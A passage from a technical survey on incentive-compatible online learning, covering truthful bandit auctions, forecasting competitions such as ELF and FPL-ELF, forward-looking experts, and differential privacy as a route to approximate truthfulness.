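An example with two advertisers and a million rounds shows the idea of the proof. Suppose both click rates are 0.50, except that one of them may be 0.51. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$ displays. If the mechanism explores much less than this and the bids are equal, it cannot reliably pick the better ad. It then loses 0.01 per round in a sizeable fraction of the million rounds, for a total loss of order 10,000. If it does explore that much, consider the case where the click rates are equal but the advertisers' values are 1 and 0.5. Exploration ignores bids, so it lasts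 just as long, and each display of the less valuable ad loses 0.25. The total loss is again of order 10,000.

Truthful mechanisms therefore also do badly on easy problems. When the best ad is ahead of the others by a fixed margin, good bandit algorithms have regret of order $\log T$. An exploration-separated rule with worst-case regret of order $T^{2/3}$ still has regret of nearly order $T^{2/3}$ on these problems, because the margin may come from the bids, and the rule cannot use bids to shorten exploration.

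For two advertisers, the bound applies to every deterministic mechanism that satisfies the conditions of the theorem above. For three or more, the proof also assumes that a change in one advertiser's bid never moves a round from a second advertiser to a third. As of the 2013 version of the paper, it was still unknown whether the bound holds without this assumption. If the allocation may depend on the currency unit, the proven bound is $T^{2/3}$ without the factor $K^{1/3}$.

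Devanur and Kakade let advertisers change their bids every round and compare the auction's revenue with that of a second-price auction with known click rates. In the example with bids of 2.00 and 1.50, this benchmark earns 0.18 per round. A benchmark of 0.20 would be unfair, since a truthful auction could earn that much only if A's value were known. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) measures revenue regret the same way.

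Devanur and Kakade prove a lower bound on regret of order $T^{2/3}$ with two advertisers, for auctions that show an ad in every round and do not depend on the currency unit. The bound holds even if advertisers bid only once and the auctioneer sets all payments at the end, which makes truthfulness easier to achieve. It also holds if truthful bidding fails to be optimal with some small constant probability. Their upper bound matches it up to logarithmic factors. They call the extra factor of $T^{1/6}$, relative to the $T^{1/2}$ regret possible without truthfulness, the "price of truthfulness"; over a million rounds, it equals 10.

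Randomising the choice of ads does not by itself avoid Devanur and Kakade's bound, which also covers randomised auctions that are truthful for every sequence of clicks and every outcome of the auction's random draws.

### Restoring $\sqrt T$ with random payments

The solution is to require honesty to be optimal only on average over those random draws. In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) show how to turn any monotone allocation rule into a mechanism that is truthful in this sense and runs the rule only once.

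The integral over lower bids is the difficult part of Myerson's formula. The new mechanism estimates it separately for each advertiser by occasionally running the auction with a lower bid.

1. With probability $1-\mu$, it leaves the bid alone. Otherwise it multiplies the bid by $u^{1/(1-\mu)}$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. It runs the allocation rule on the resulting bids.
3. If it left the bid alone, the advertiser pays the original bid for every click. If it lowered the bid, the advertiser pays nothing and *receives* $1/\mu-1$ times the original bid for every click.

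In the two-round example, lowering A's bid from 2 to 0.8 would put B's ad in round 1 and reveal whether the user clicked. The payment can then be computed without guesswork, because the mechanism has shown the ad in every case where the click information affects the payment. The factor $1/\mu$ compensates for how rarely these cases occur.

A one-round example with $\mu=0.1$ illustrates the incentives. The advertiser values a click at 1 and gets it if the bid, after any reduction, is at least 0.5.

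| Bid | Chance of the click | Expected payment | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.915 | 0.458 | 0.457 |
| 1 (honest) | 0.946 | 0.482 | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 0.517 | 0.454 |

The honest bid gives the highest expected gain, and the average price per click is about 0.51, close to the second price of 0.5.

To get low regret, the designers still need a bandit algorithm that is monotone in the bids. They prove that a version of the standard algorithm UCB1, which shows the ad with the highest optimistic estimate, is monotone on average over users' clicks, though not for every sequence of clicks. If users would ignore both ads in round 1 and click on either in round 2, an advertiser may do better by losing the first round and winning the second.

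Their own algorithm, NewCB, avoids this. It shows the ads in a fixed rotation and drops an ad once its bid times its click rate is clearly below another's. A dropped ad's turns go to one of the remaining ads, but the algorithm ignores clicks from those extra displays. The resulting mechanism is truthful for every sequence of clicks, on average over its own random draws, and has regret $O(\sqrt{KT\log T})$. On easy problems its regret is again of order $\log T$. Since NewCB itself is deterministic, the $T^{2/3}$ bound for deterministic mechanisms must come from the missing payment information, not from a lack of good monotone algorithms.

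### The price in volatility

The theorem sets $\mu=1/T$. With ten advertisers and 100,000 rounds, only about one auction in 10,000 lowers anyone's bid. In the others, advertisers pay their full bids for every click and make no profit. When a bid is lowered, an advertiser may receive 99,999 times the reported value of the clicks, so the auctioneer's revenue can be hugely negative. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins suggest that running many independent auctions would reduce this risk.

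A less extreme $\mu$ also preserves the $\sqrt T$ rate. Lowering bids reduces welfare by at most $\mu KT$ when values are at most 1, so $\mu=1/\sqrt{KT}$ adds at most $\sqrt{KT}$ to the regret. In this example, $\mu$ would be 1/1,000 and the largest payout would be 999 times the reported value. However, the mechanism would lose its $\log T$ guarantee on easy problems.

Advertisers never lose money by bidding honestly, but honesty is their best choice only if they are indifferent to risk. In the one-round case, an honest advertiser breaks even with probability 0.9 and gains 10 with probability 0.046. Bidding 0.6 instead gains 0.4 with probability 0.9, and the expected gain is only 0.007 lower. Most advertisers would probably prefer the lower bid.

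Wilkens and Sivan prove in *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) that no general conversion of this kind has a better worst-case trade-off between welfare and the variance of payments. A mechanism designed for bandit auctions might still do better. The conversion also needs a monotone algorithm, and the $\sqrt T$ result assumes fixed click rates. For clicks that an adversary chooses in advance, the best truthful mechanism in these papers has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The papers leave open whether a truthful mechanism can achieve lower regret in this setting.

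### Advertisers and forecasters

The bandit algorithms for forecasters in the previous section achieve $\sqrt T$ regret for arbitrary sequences of events, without random payouts. The forecasting problem differs from the auctioneer's in several ways.

| | Advertisers | Myopic forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| What they might lie about | The value of a click | The probability of an event |
| What they want | Valuable clicks at low prices | A larger share of the weight |
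| What secures honesty | Payments in money | A proper loss |
| Period that honesty must cover | The whole auction | The next update |
| When honesty is best | For every sequence of clicks | On average, given the expert's belief |

The last row shows why the lower bounds do not transfer directly. No forecasting mechanism that rewards accuracy can make honesty optimal for every outcome, because an expert who reported 0.7 would always have scored better by reporting whichever of 0 or 1 turned out to be correct.

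The missing information also matters less to a myopic forecaster than to an advertiser. An advertiser's bid helps determine which ads the mechanism shows, and so which clicks it can use to set the price. But the learner can score a selected forecaster's report without knowing what any other expert would have said.

Auctions are also easier to design when honesty has to be optimal only within the current round. *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) requires only this, partly because the usual way to make honesty optimal over the whole auction, exploring first and then fixing the estimates, is impractical when user queries keep changing. Another option is to require honesty to be optimal only when the others are honest too. In *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025) study bandit arms that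 can hide part of their rewards from the learner. Their mechanism has an equilibrium in which the arms disclose as much as possible, and its regret is $O(\sqrt{T\log T})$ against the second-best arm's average reward. In another setting, *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) achieves truthfulness with high probability and regret of about $\sqrt T$. Allowing truthfulness to fail with small probability would not be enough on its own to achieve that regret in pay-per-click auctions, because Devanur and Kakade's bound already allows for such failures.

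The risk of letting reports influence what the learner observes next does carry over to expert advice. A forecaster who cares about later rounds is more like an advertiser, because today's report affects whom the learner selects tomorrow and therefore whose losses it sees. Exploration separation removes that influence by making the learning rounds independent of the reports, and Komiyama and colleagues use it in their bandit mechanism for experts who plan ahead. The random payouts are harder to adapt because an auctioneer can multiply a payment by 1,000, whereas a forecaster's reward cannot exceed 1 if it is the chance of being selected.

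## Experts who plan ahead

A forecaster who competes for an end-of-season prize cares about more than the next round, and may give up some standing now for a better chance of winning later. The truthful forecasting algorithms in the earlier sections guarantee honesty only from experts who look one round ahead. Freeman and colleagues show that WSU is not exactly truthful for experts who look further ahead, though the gain from lying in their example is tiny. Komiyama and colleagues found the first algorithms that are exactly truthful for such experts and have no regret. These algorithms have weaker regret guarantees than WSU, and their truthfulness depends on an assumption about beliefs that is hard to satisfy when experts are unsure how good their rivals are.

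### What a forward-looking expert values

In a model that Frongillo and colleagues introduced, an expert in round $t$ attaches a value $\alpha_i(s\mid t)\ge 0$ to being selected in each later round $s$. The expert reports so as to maximise

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{s=t+1}^{T+1}\alpha_i(s\mid t)\,\pi_{i,s}\Bigr],$$

where $\pi_{i,s}$ is the expert's chance of selection in round $s$. At least one of the values must be positive, and the learner makes one extra selection after round $T$ so that the last report also matters. A myopic expert puts all the value on round $t+1$, while a final-prize expert puts all of it on round $T+1$. An expert who earns a fee for every selection values all later rounds equally, and an impatient one values distant rounds less. The values may also change over time, so the model allows for inconsistent preferences.

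Honest reporting is optimal for all these experts if and only if it maximises an expert's chance of selection in each later round taken separately. If it does, it also maximises any weighted sum of those chances. The condition is necessary because some expert might care about only one round.

### Why WSU is no longer exactly truthful

With two experts, the WSU update for the first expert simplifies to

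$$\pi_{1,t+1}=\pi_{1,t}+\eta\,\pi_{1,t}(1-\pi_{1,t})(\ell_{2,t}-\ell_{1,t}).$$

The factor $\pi_{1,t}(1-\pi_{1,t})$ determines how much share is at stake, and it is largest when the two shares are equal. Unlike a myopic expert, an expert who looks two rounds ahead can influence this factor, because today's report affects tomorrow's share and therefore how much is at stake tomorrow.

In the example from Freeman and colleagues, both experts start with a share of one half. The first expert's beliefs are 0.7 in round 1 and 0.6 in round 2, and the second expert reports 0.4 and then 0. The first expert cares only about their share after both rounds. They expect to beat their rival in round 2, so they want a large stake in that round, and the stake is larger on average if their share stays close to one half. They can reduce the swing in round 1 by moving their report slightly towards the rival's.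 With $\eta=0.5$, the best first report is about 0.694 instead of 0.7, which raises the expert's expected final share of about 0.556 by roughly 0.000004. With $\eta=0.1$, the gain is about one billionth.

Freeman and colleagues use a report of 0.699 and state that this lie benefits the expert when $\eta$ is above 0.0703. The update formula gives a threshold of about 0.149, but a smaller lie still benefits the expert at lower values of $\eta$, so their conclusion still holds. They leave open whether other examples allow larger gains.

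### Prizes for the highest total score

Final-prize experts have much stronger reasons to lie in an ordinary contest, where the prize goes to whoever has the highest total score. Frongillo and colleagues give an example with one event, whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob scores highest if the event happens and Charlie does if it doesn't. If Alice reports anything above 0.9 or below 0.1, she wins half the time.

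The best lie is sometimes a small one. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider three forecasters estimating a quantity they all believe is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report 0.5, each has a one in three chance of winning. A forecaster who instead reports just below 0.5 wins almost half the time.

Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's college basketball contest in 2017. He told Kaggle afterwards, in an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five. His account confirms that at least one successful entrant optimised for the prize, but not how much accuracy the contest lost as a result or how many others did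 the same.

Changing the scoring formula cannot fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule makes honesty strictly best. With a fixed number of yes-or-no events, there are finitely many sets of outcomes in which a forecaster could win, but infinitely many possible reports. At least two different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of them does equally well by reporting the other.

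### The event lottery

Witkowski and colleagues therefore choose the winner partly at random. Their mechanism, which they introduced in 2018 as the Event-Lotteries Forecaster Selection Mechanism, or ELF, works as follows once all the outcomes are known. (The 2021 version of the paper calls this mechanism I-ELF, for independent events, and uses the name ELF for a simpler one.)

1. For each event, it gives every forecaster a score $s_i=1-\ell_i$ between 0 and 1, using a proper loss.
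2. It holds a lottery for each event and awards one point. Forecaster $i$ gets the point with probability
$$f_i=\frac1K+\frac1K\Bigl(s_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j\Bigr).$$
3. It gives the prize to the forecaster with the most points and breaks ties at random.

Everyone starts with a $1/K$ chance of each point, and the chance rises or falls with the difference between their own score and the others' average. The chances add up to one because the scores cancel, as they do in a weighted-score wager with equal stakes. In the example with Alice, Bob and Charlie, squared error gives these chances:

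| Forecaster | Report | Chance of the point if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.107 | 0.307 |
| Charlie | 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.507 | 0.307 |

If Alice reports 1 instead, her average chance falls to 0.303.

To see why honesty is best over many events, suppose that the points for all but one have already been awarded. Getting the remaining point can only help a forecaster win the prize, and a rival getting it can only hurt. A higher score on that event raises the forecaster's own chance of the point and lowers every rival's, and because the score is proper, an honest report maximises the expected score. The same reasoning applies to each event, provided that the forecaster does not expect one event to reveal anything about another. Attitudes to risk make no difference, because a forecaster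 either wins the prize or does not.

The lotteries make it harder to identify the best forecaster. If the three forecasters kept making these reports for a series of coin-flip events, Alice would need about 400 events to have a 95 per cent chance of winning under ELF. If everyone reported honestly anyway, choosing the forecaster with the highest total score would identify her about as reliably after only 25 events.

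This problem gets worse with more forecasters. Suppose one of 100 forecasters is always certain and right, and the other 99 are always certain and wrong. The perfect forecaster wins each point with probability 0.02, and each of the others wins it with probability just under 0.01. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster has two points on average, but the luckiest of the other 99 usually has at least four. Frongillo and colleagues use this example to prove that ELF needs on the order of $K\log K$ events before the best forecaster reliably has the most points. They extend the lower bound to every mechanism that awards one point per event in independent lotteries, provided the lotteries are truthful, treat forecasters symmetrically and never let a forecaster's improvement help a rival.

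They also prove an upper bound of order $K\log K/\varepsilon^2$ on the number of events needed, where $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the organiser will accept. The original analysis gave a bound of order $K^2\log K/\varepsilon^2$. If experts report honestly, picking the one with the highest total score needs only on the order of $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ events.

In a contest the size of Kaggle's in 2017, ELF would have picked the winner almost at random. The 442 entrants forecast all 2,278 possible pairings of teams. Even if every pairing had been played, a perfect forecaster facing 441 rivals who were wrong about everything would have won under ELF only about one time in five. The chance would have been lower still in the real contest, because a knockout tournament of 68 teams has just 67 games.

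### From a contest to a learning algorithm

A learner can use any contest rule by rerunning the contest on all past rounds before each new one and selecting the winner. Freeman and colleagues point out that ELF has linear regret when used this way. If two experts are always certain and always disagree, ELF's lottery gives each round's point to the correct expert with probability 1, so the learner follows whoever has been right more often. If the experts take turns being wrong, the learner selects at random when they are tied and otherwise selects the expert who is about to be wrong. It loses 0.75 per round on average, while each expert loses 0.5.

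Their modified version, ELF-X, compares each expert with the average of all the experts, including that expert. The correct expert in the example now gets the point with probability 0.75, so the learner no longer switches predictably. Freeman and colleagues show that ELF-X is truthful for experts who plan ahead, but they could not prove that it has no regret. On the football forecasts, its regret appeared to grow more slowly than the number of games, especially with five forecasters, but was higher than WSU's. They expect WSU to be the better choice in practice even for experts who plan ahead, because its regret was lower and those experts gained little by lying in the example.

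### Sad lotteries

Komiyama and colleagues obtained a regret bound by changing the lottery in three ways. A point now counts against an expert, so they call it a "sad" point. An expert's chance of getting one depends only on that expert's own loss, and in some rounds nobody gets a point. The chances also vary less with the loss than in ELF, which keeps the lottery random even for perfect forecasts. The resulting algorithm, FPL-ELF, does the following before each round:

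1. For every past round, it picks one expert uniformly at random as the candidate.
2. It gives the candidate a sad point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is the candidate's loss in that past round.
3. It selects the expert with the fewest sad points and breaks ties at random.

A candidate with a loss of 0.04 gets the point with probability 0.51, and one with a loss of 0.64 gets it with probability 0.66. The algorithm replaces all these draws with new ones before each selection. If it kept them, an expert who knew they were ten points behind with five rounds left could not catch up and would have nothing to lose by lying. With new draws, any past or present report might still decide a later selection, so honesty is strictly better than every alternative.

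However, the incentive to report honestly is weak. With ten experts, an expert whose report is 0.1 away from their belief raises their expected chance of a sad point by only 0.00025 in each draw, and a single point rarely decides who has the fewest.

FPL-ELF is an instance of Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to each expert's total past loss and selects the expert with the lowest result. In any past round, an expert gets a sad point with probability $\frac1K(\frac12+\frac14\ell)$. Multiplying the expert's points from that round (0 or 1) by $4K$ and subtracting 2 therefore gives a random number whose average is $\ell$. The expert with the fewest sad points also has the lowest total of these noisy losses.

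This interpretation makes a regret proof possible. The proof uses a version of the algorithm that keeps its old draws. If the outcomes and the experts' beliefs do not depend on the learner's selections, this version selects each expert with the same probability as the original in every round, so the two have the same expected regret.

- A learner that could see each round's sad points before selecting would have no regret on the noisy losses. The real learner does worse only in rounds where the leader changes, by at most $4K$ each time.
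- The leader can lose the lead only by getting a sad point, which requires being the candidate. That has probability $1/K$. Another expert must also be within a point of the leader, which has probability of order $\sqrt{K/t}$ in round $t$, up to a logarithm.
- Multiplying these quantities and adding over all rounds gives a total of order $\sqrt{TK}\log T$. The noise in the experts' total losses adds a term of order $\sqrt{TK\log K}$.

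The second step uses the fact that points count against an expert. If they counted in an expert's favor, the leader could fall behind whenever another expert won one, which happens in nearly every round.

The final bound is $O(\sqrt{TK}\log T)$ for $T\ge K$, compared with $O(\sqrt{T\ln K})$ for WSU. The factor $\sqrt K$ appears because the algorithm uses only one expert's loss from each past round, even though all of them are available. The constants are also large. With ten experts, the noise term in the proof is $16\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, which exceeds $T$ until about 5,900 rounds, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee over as few rounds as a football season.

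### When the learner sees one report

The bandit version explores in a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds, where it selects an expert uniformly at random and stores the loss. In the other rounds, it redraws the sad points for the stored losses and selects the expert with the fewest. Pay-per-click auctions separate exploration from exploitation in the same way, with the same increase in regret. Exploring adds at most $\varepsilon T$ to the regret, and learning from only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds adds about $\sqrt{TK/\varepsilon}$. The two terms are equal at $\varepsilon=(K/T)^{1/3}$, which gives regret of $O(T^{2/3}K^{1/3}\log T)$. With ten experts and 100,000 rounds, the algorithm then explores in about 4,640 rounds.

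The algorithm remains truthful if experts know which past rounds were exploratory, but the learner must not reveal whether the current round is exploratory until the expert has reported. The algorithm never uses a report from a non-exploratory round after that round, so an expert who recognised such a round could lie without penalty. Even without knowing the current round's type, an expert who is often selected can infer that most of their reports will not count.

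### Two assumptions about beliefs

Proofs of truthfulness also depend on what experts are assumed to believe about each other. The simplest assumption is that beliefs are immutable, meaning that an expert treats the others' reports as fixed numbers that contain no information about the outcome. This suits people who agree to disagree and bet on it, but not experts who would change their minds after hearing what others think.

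Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which this difference matters. Four forecasters each receive a private signal about an event that they all initially give a 50 per cent chance. The first forecaster's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the others' signals 70 per cent. The mechanism, from a family proposed by Lambert and colleagues, compares the forecasters in pairs and multiplies each comparison by a factor that rises with the reports of the other two. Honesty would be best if those reports were fixed, because the factor would then be constant. But the others are more likely to report high probabilities if the event is going to happen, so the first forecaster expects a factor of 0.60 if it happens and 0.45 if it does not. After a favourable signal, this forecaster believes the probability is 0.8 but does best by reporting 0.843.

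ELF and FPL-ELF do not have this problem, because other experts' reports don't change how much an expert's own score counts. They rely instead on belief independence, which means that each expert believes the outcome and the others' reports in one round are independent of those in any other round. Within a round, the expert may believe anything, even that a rival is always right.

Komiyama and colleagues describe how truthfulness fails without this condition. Suppose an expert thinks a rival will keep doing badly after a bad round 1 but will be unbeatable after a good one. The expert can win only if the rival does badly in round 1, so the expert benefits from choosing the round 1 report that is best in that case.

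Planning ahead can distort reports substantially under FPL-ELF. Suppose an expert competing for a final prize has one rival and believes that every event has probability 0.5. The expert also believes that the rival will predict every later outcome perfectly if the first event doesn't happen, but will know nothing about later events and report 0.5 each time if it does. A point in round 1 is more likely to decide the prize if the race is close, which is more likely if the first event happens, so the expert gains by reporting above 0.5. The best first report is about 0.58 with 400 further rounds and about 0.81 with 1,600. This distortion is far larger than in the WSU example, where beliefs were independent, even though FPL-ELF is the "exactly truthful" algorithm.

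Belief independence is a strong assumption for repeated forecasting. An expert who is unsure how skilful a rival is violates it, because the rival's early forecasts are evidence about the later ones. A pollster who expects errors in one state to recur in others on the same election night also violates it. The simpler mechanism from Witkowski and colleagues avoids the assumption by holding the lottery for one randomly chosen event and giving the winner the whole prize. This mechanism is truthful however the events are related, but even a perfect forecaster wins with probability at most $2/K$. A learner that selected experts this way would have linear regret whenever only one of many experts forecast well.

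### Proved and conjectured limits

It is not known whether exact truthfulness for forward-looking experts requires this much regret. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that it does, but as of February 2025 they had not proved it for either kind of feedback. The proved lower bounds in the table apply even if all experts are honest.

| Feedback | Regret achieved | Proved lower bound | Conjectured lower bound |
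|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | $\sqrt{TK}\log T$ | $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ | $\sqrt{TK}$ |
| Bandit | $T^{2/3}K^{1/3}\log T$ | $\sqrt{TK}$ | Order $T^{2/3}$ in $T$ |

The $K\log K$ bound on events does not settle the question, because it covers only contests that award one point per event. The $T^{2/3}$ bounds do not settle it either, because the one for auctions concerns a different problem and the one for WSU-UX applies only to that algorithm.

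The main evidence for the full-information conjecture is that an obvious improvement fails. If every expert had their own sad lottery in every round, the learner would use all the losses, and with honest experts the factor $\sqrt K$ would disappear. But Komiyama and colleagues prove that this version is not truthful, even with two experts and two rounds. Suppose A believes the first event has probability 0.5, and B reports 0. In round 2, A is certain of the outcome and B is certain of the opposite. A expects to do better than B in round 2, so avoiding a point in round 1 matters more to A if B has avoided one too. B is more likely to avoid one if the first event does not happen, so A does best by reporting about 0.478. Using one candidate per round prevents this, because B cannot get a point in a round where A is the candidate.

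Under bandit feedback, the learner can restore the faster rate of $O(\sqrt{TK}\log T)$ by consulting one additional, randomly chosen expert each round and using that expert as the candidate. This doubles the cost when each report has a fixed fee. With full information, the learner can avoid the factor $\sqrt K$ by accepting approximate truthfulness. Frongillo and colleagues show that multiplicative weights keeps belief regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for forward-looking experts with immutable beliefs.

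## Approximate truthfulness from stability and differential privacy

A learner that gives up exact truthfulness can still aim for one of two weaker guarantees, either that experts gain little by lying or that their reports stay close to their beliefs. Differential privacy provides only the first. Frongillo and colleagues prove the second for Hedge, even when experts plan ahead. They conclude that strategic experts do not increase the learner's regret, but this holds only for the rate at which regret grows, not for the constants, and it depends on assumptions about what experts believe.

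### Private mechanisms limit the gain from lying

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records contribute to a published result. Each possible result should be almost equally likely whatever any one person's record contains, so that publishing it reveals little about that person. Formally, a mechanism is $\lambda$-differentially private if

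$$\Pr[o\mid x]\le e^{\lambda}\,\Pr[o\mid x']$$

for every possible decision $o$ and any two sets of reports $x$ and $x'$ that differ in only one person's report. (The usual symbol is $\varepsilon$, which here stands for accuracy.)

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that a mechanism with this property also gives people little reason to lie. Suppose a person's utility $u(o)$ lies between 0 and 1 for every decision. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, gives a short proof:

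$$\mathbb E[u\mid\text{truth}]\;\ge\;e^{-\lambda}\,\mathbb E[u\mid\text{lie}]\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E[u\mid\text{lie}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[u\mid\text{lie}]-\lambda.$$

The first step applies the privacy condition to each decision and adds up the results. With $\lambda=0.01$, a person can gain at most one hundredth of the difference between the best and worst possible utility by lying. This bound holds whatever the person wants, whereas a proper loss encourages honesty only in people who want a low expected loss. The privacy condition also limits collusion, because $k$ people who change their reports together can change any probability by a factor of at most $e^{k\lambda}$.

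### Hedge as an exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's general tool is the exponential mechanism. The designer gives each decision a quality score $q(x,o)$ that depends on the reports, and the mechanism chooses at random with probabilities

$$\Pr[o\mid x]\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,q(x,o)}{2\Delta}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the most that one person's report can change the quality of any decision. Good decisions are exponentially more likely than bad ones, but no single report changes the probabilities much.

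Hedge has this form. It selects expert $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta\sum_t\ell_{i,t}}$, so the decision is which expert to select, and its quality is minus that expert's total loss. One report changes a total loss by at most 1, so $\Delta=1$ and $\lambda=2\eta$. Because the report changes only one expert's total, a direct calculation gives $\lambda=\eta$.

With a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$, one false report can therefore raise an expert's chance of selection in any later round by at most about 1 per cent of its value. If ten experts have equal shares, the chance rises from 0.1 to no more than 0.1009. In absolute terms, the largest possible increase from any starting share is about $\eta/4$, or 0.0025.

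This limit covers one report, but an expert in a long series makes thousands. Changing $k$ of them can multiply the expert's chance of selection by up to $e^{k\eta}$. With ten experts and $\eta$ tuned for 10,000 rounds, 100 false reports could in principle more than quadruple that chance. Privacy alone therefore gives no useful protection against an expert who lies throughout the series.

### Small gains and large lies

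In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) point out a more basic weakness in the privacy limit. If no report can change a person's utility much, every report is approximately optimal, so the person has little reason to prefer the honest one. Xiao (2011), in *Is privacy compatible with truthfulness?*, likewise argues that some existing private mechanisms do not encourage truthful reporting.

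Even when an expert can gain little by lying, its best report may be far from its belief, as Hedge with absolute loss shows. The privacy calculation doesn't require a proper loss, so at $\eta=0.01$ a lie still gains at most 1 per cent. But an expert who believes 0.6 does best by reporting 1, whatever the others report. That report loses most of the information in the belief, even though it raises the expert's chance of selection by only about 0.00007 if ten experts have equal shares.

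Nissim and colleagues describe a market in which such lies do damage. A seller of a digital product can charge 0.5 or 1 and chooses between them with the exponential mechanism, which favors the price with the higher revenue. Suppose there are 10,000 buyers, each of whom values the product at 1.25 but could claim to value it at only 0.75, and $\lambda=0.01$. If everyone is honest, the seller almost certainly charges 1. Each low claim makes the price of 0.5 slightly more likely, so a low claim is always a buyer's best choice, although it never gains the buyer more than about 0.0006. If all the buyers do this, the seller almost certainly charges 0.5 and loses half the revenue.

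### Giving honesty an advantage

One remedy is to hold people to what they claimed. In the auction that Roth describes, the seller uses a private mechanism to choose the price and then sells only to buyers whose stated value is at least that high. In the example, a buyer who claims 0.75 can no longer buy at a price of 1 and misses a purchase worth 0.25. The false claim lowers the probability of that price by at most 0.5 per cent in relative terms, so the expected loss is about 100 times the expected gain, and honesty is now strictly best.

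The seller must still choose the price in a differentially private way. Nissim and colleagues give an example in which the seller holds buyers to their claims but nearly always charges the revenue-maximising price. One honest buyer among many who claim low values could then push the price up from almost nothing to 1, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to claim a low value.

Their own remedy is to choose at random between two mechanisms. The designer uses the exponential mechanism with probability $1-q$ and a "commitment mechanism" with probability $q$. The commitment mechanism ignores the reports when it chooses a decision, then makes each person act as if their report were true. In the market example, it picks a price at random and makes everyone buy or not buy according to their stated value, so a buyer who lies loses at least 0.25 half the time. By the general theorem, honesty is strictly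 dominant if the expected loss from lying, here $0.125q$, is at least $2\lambda$. This requires $q=0.16$, and average revenue is 0.96 per buyer instead of 0.5. In larger populations the designer can lower both $\lambda$ and $q$, and the shortfall from the optimum shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ for $n$ people.

The theorem assumes a finite number of possible reports, whereas forecasters can report any probability. Nissim and colleagues study a continuous case in which people report where they live along a line, and a planner decides where to build facilities. A lie of size $d$ can gain a person an amount proportional to $d$ under the exponential mechanism, but the commitment mechanism is only guaranteed to impose a loss proportional to $d^2$. Very small lies may therefore still benefit the person, but honesty is always better than a lie above a certain size, so the planner can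 rely on reports being nearly true.

### Reports that stay close to beliefs

Frongillo and colleagues use this stronger guarantee for forecasters. They call a mechanism $\gamma$-approximately truthful if every report more than $\gamma$ away from the expert's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report does better whatever the other experts report. Any report that is not strictly dominated is therefore within $\gamma$ of the expert's belief, including the best response to any particular set of reports from the other experts.

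They point out that adding randomness is an easy way to keep the gain from lying small. For example, a contest could draw its winner by lot 99 per cent of the time and otherwise give the prize to the highest scorer. No lie could raise a forecaster's chance of winning by more than 0.01, but forecasters would have the same reasons to exaggerate as in an ordinary contest.

Hedge with squared error passes the stricter test. (Frongillo and colleagues call the algorithm multiplicative weights, but their formula uses exponential weights.) Suppose an expert believes an event has probability $b$ and reports $p$, with everything else fixed, including the outcomes of all other events.

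1. Let $\pi$ be the expert's chance of selection in some later round. A small gain in score raises $\pi$ at the rate $\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)$. Write $v_1$ for the value of $\pi(1-\pi)$ if the event happens and $v_0$ for its value if it does not.
2. Raising the report slightly improves the score at the rate $2(1-p)$ if the event happens and worsens it at the rate $2p$ if it does not. The expected chance of selection therefore changes at the rate
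$$2\eta\,\bigl[\,b(1-p)\,v_1-(1-b)\,p\,v_0\,\bigr].$$
3. This is zero when
$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{v_1}{v_0}.$$
If $v_1=v_0$, honesty is best. Otherwise the expert shades the report towards the outcome after which extra score is worth more.
4. The two values cannot differ much, because one event changes each expert's total score by at most 1. Frongillo and colleagues show that $v_1/v_0$ lies between $e^{-3\eta}$ and $e^{3\eta}$.

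From this they derive $\gamma=4\eta$ for any $\eta$ below one quarter, so a learning rate of 0.01 keeps reports within 0.04 of beliefs. A sharper calculation gives a tighter bound. The ratio $v_1/v_0$ lies between $e^{-2\eta}$ and $e^{2\eta}$, so the log-odds of the best report differ from those of the belief by at most $2\eta$. A probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log-odds, so the report is within $\eta/2$ of the belief, or 0.005 in this example.

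The result holds even though the expert doesn't know the other outcomes in advance. Moving a report further beyond the limit lowers the chance of selection for every possible set of other outcomes, so it also lowers the average chance. The same is true of each later round separately. The result therefore applies to any forward-looking expert in the model from the previous section, whether they want a final prize or a fee for every selection.

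Frongillo and colleagues prove the result for a wider family of algorithms called Follow the Regularized Leader, which adds a penalty to stop the learner from moving too far towards the current leader. The penalty must have suitable curvature, which excludes a common quadratic penalty. Under that penalty, an expert who is far enough behind has no chance of being selected, so lying can't hurt their chances.

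### Adding noise to the scores

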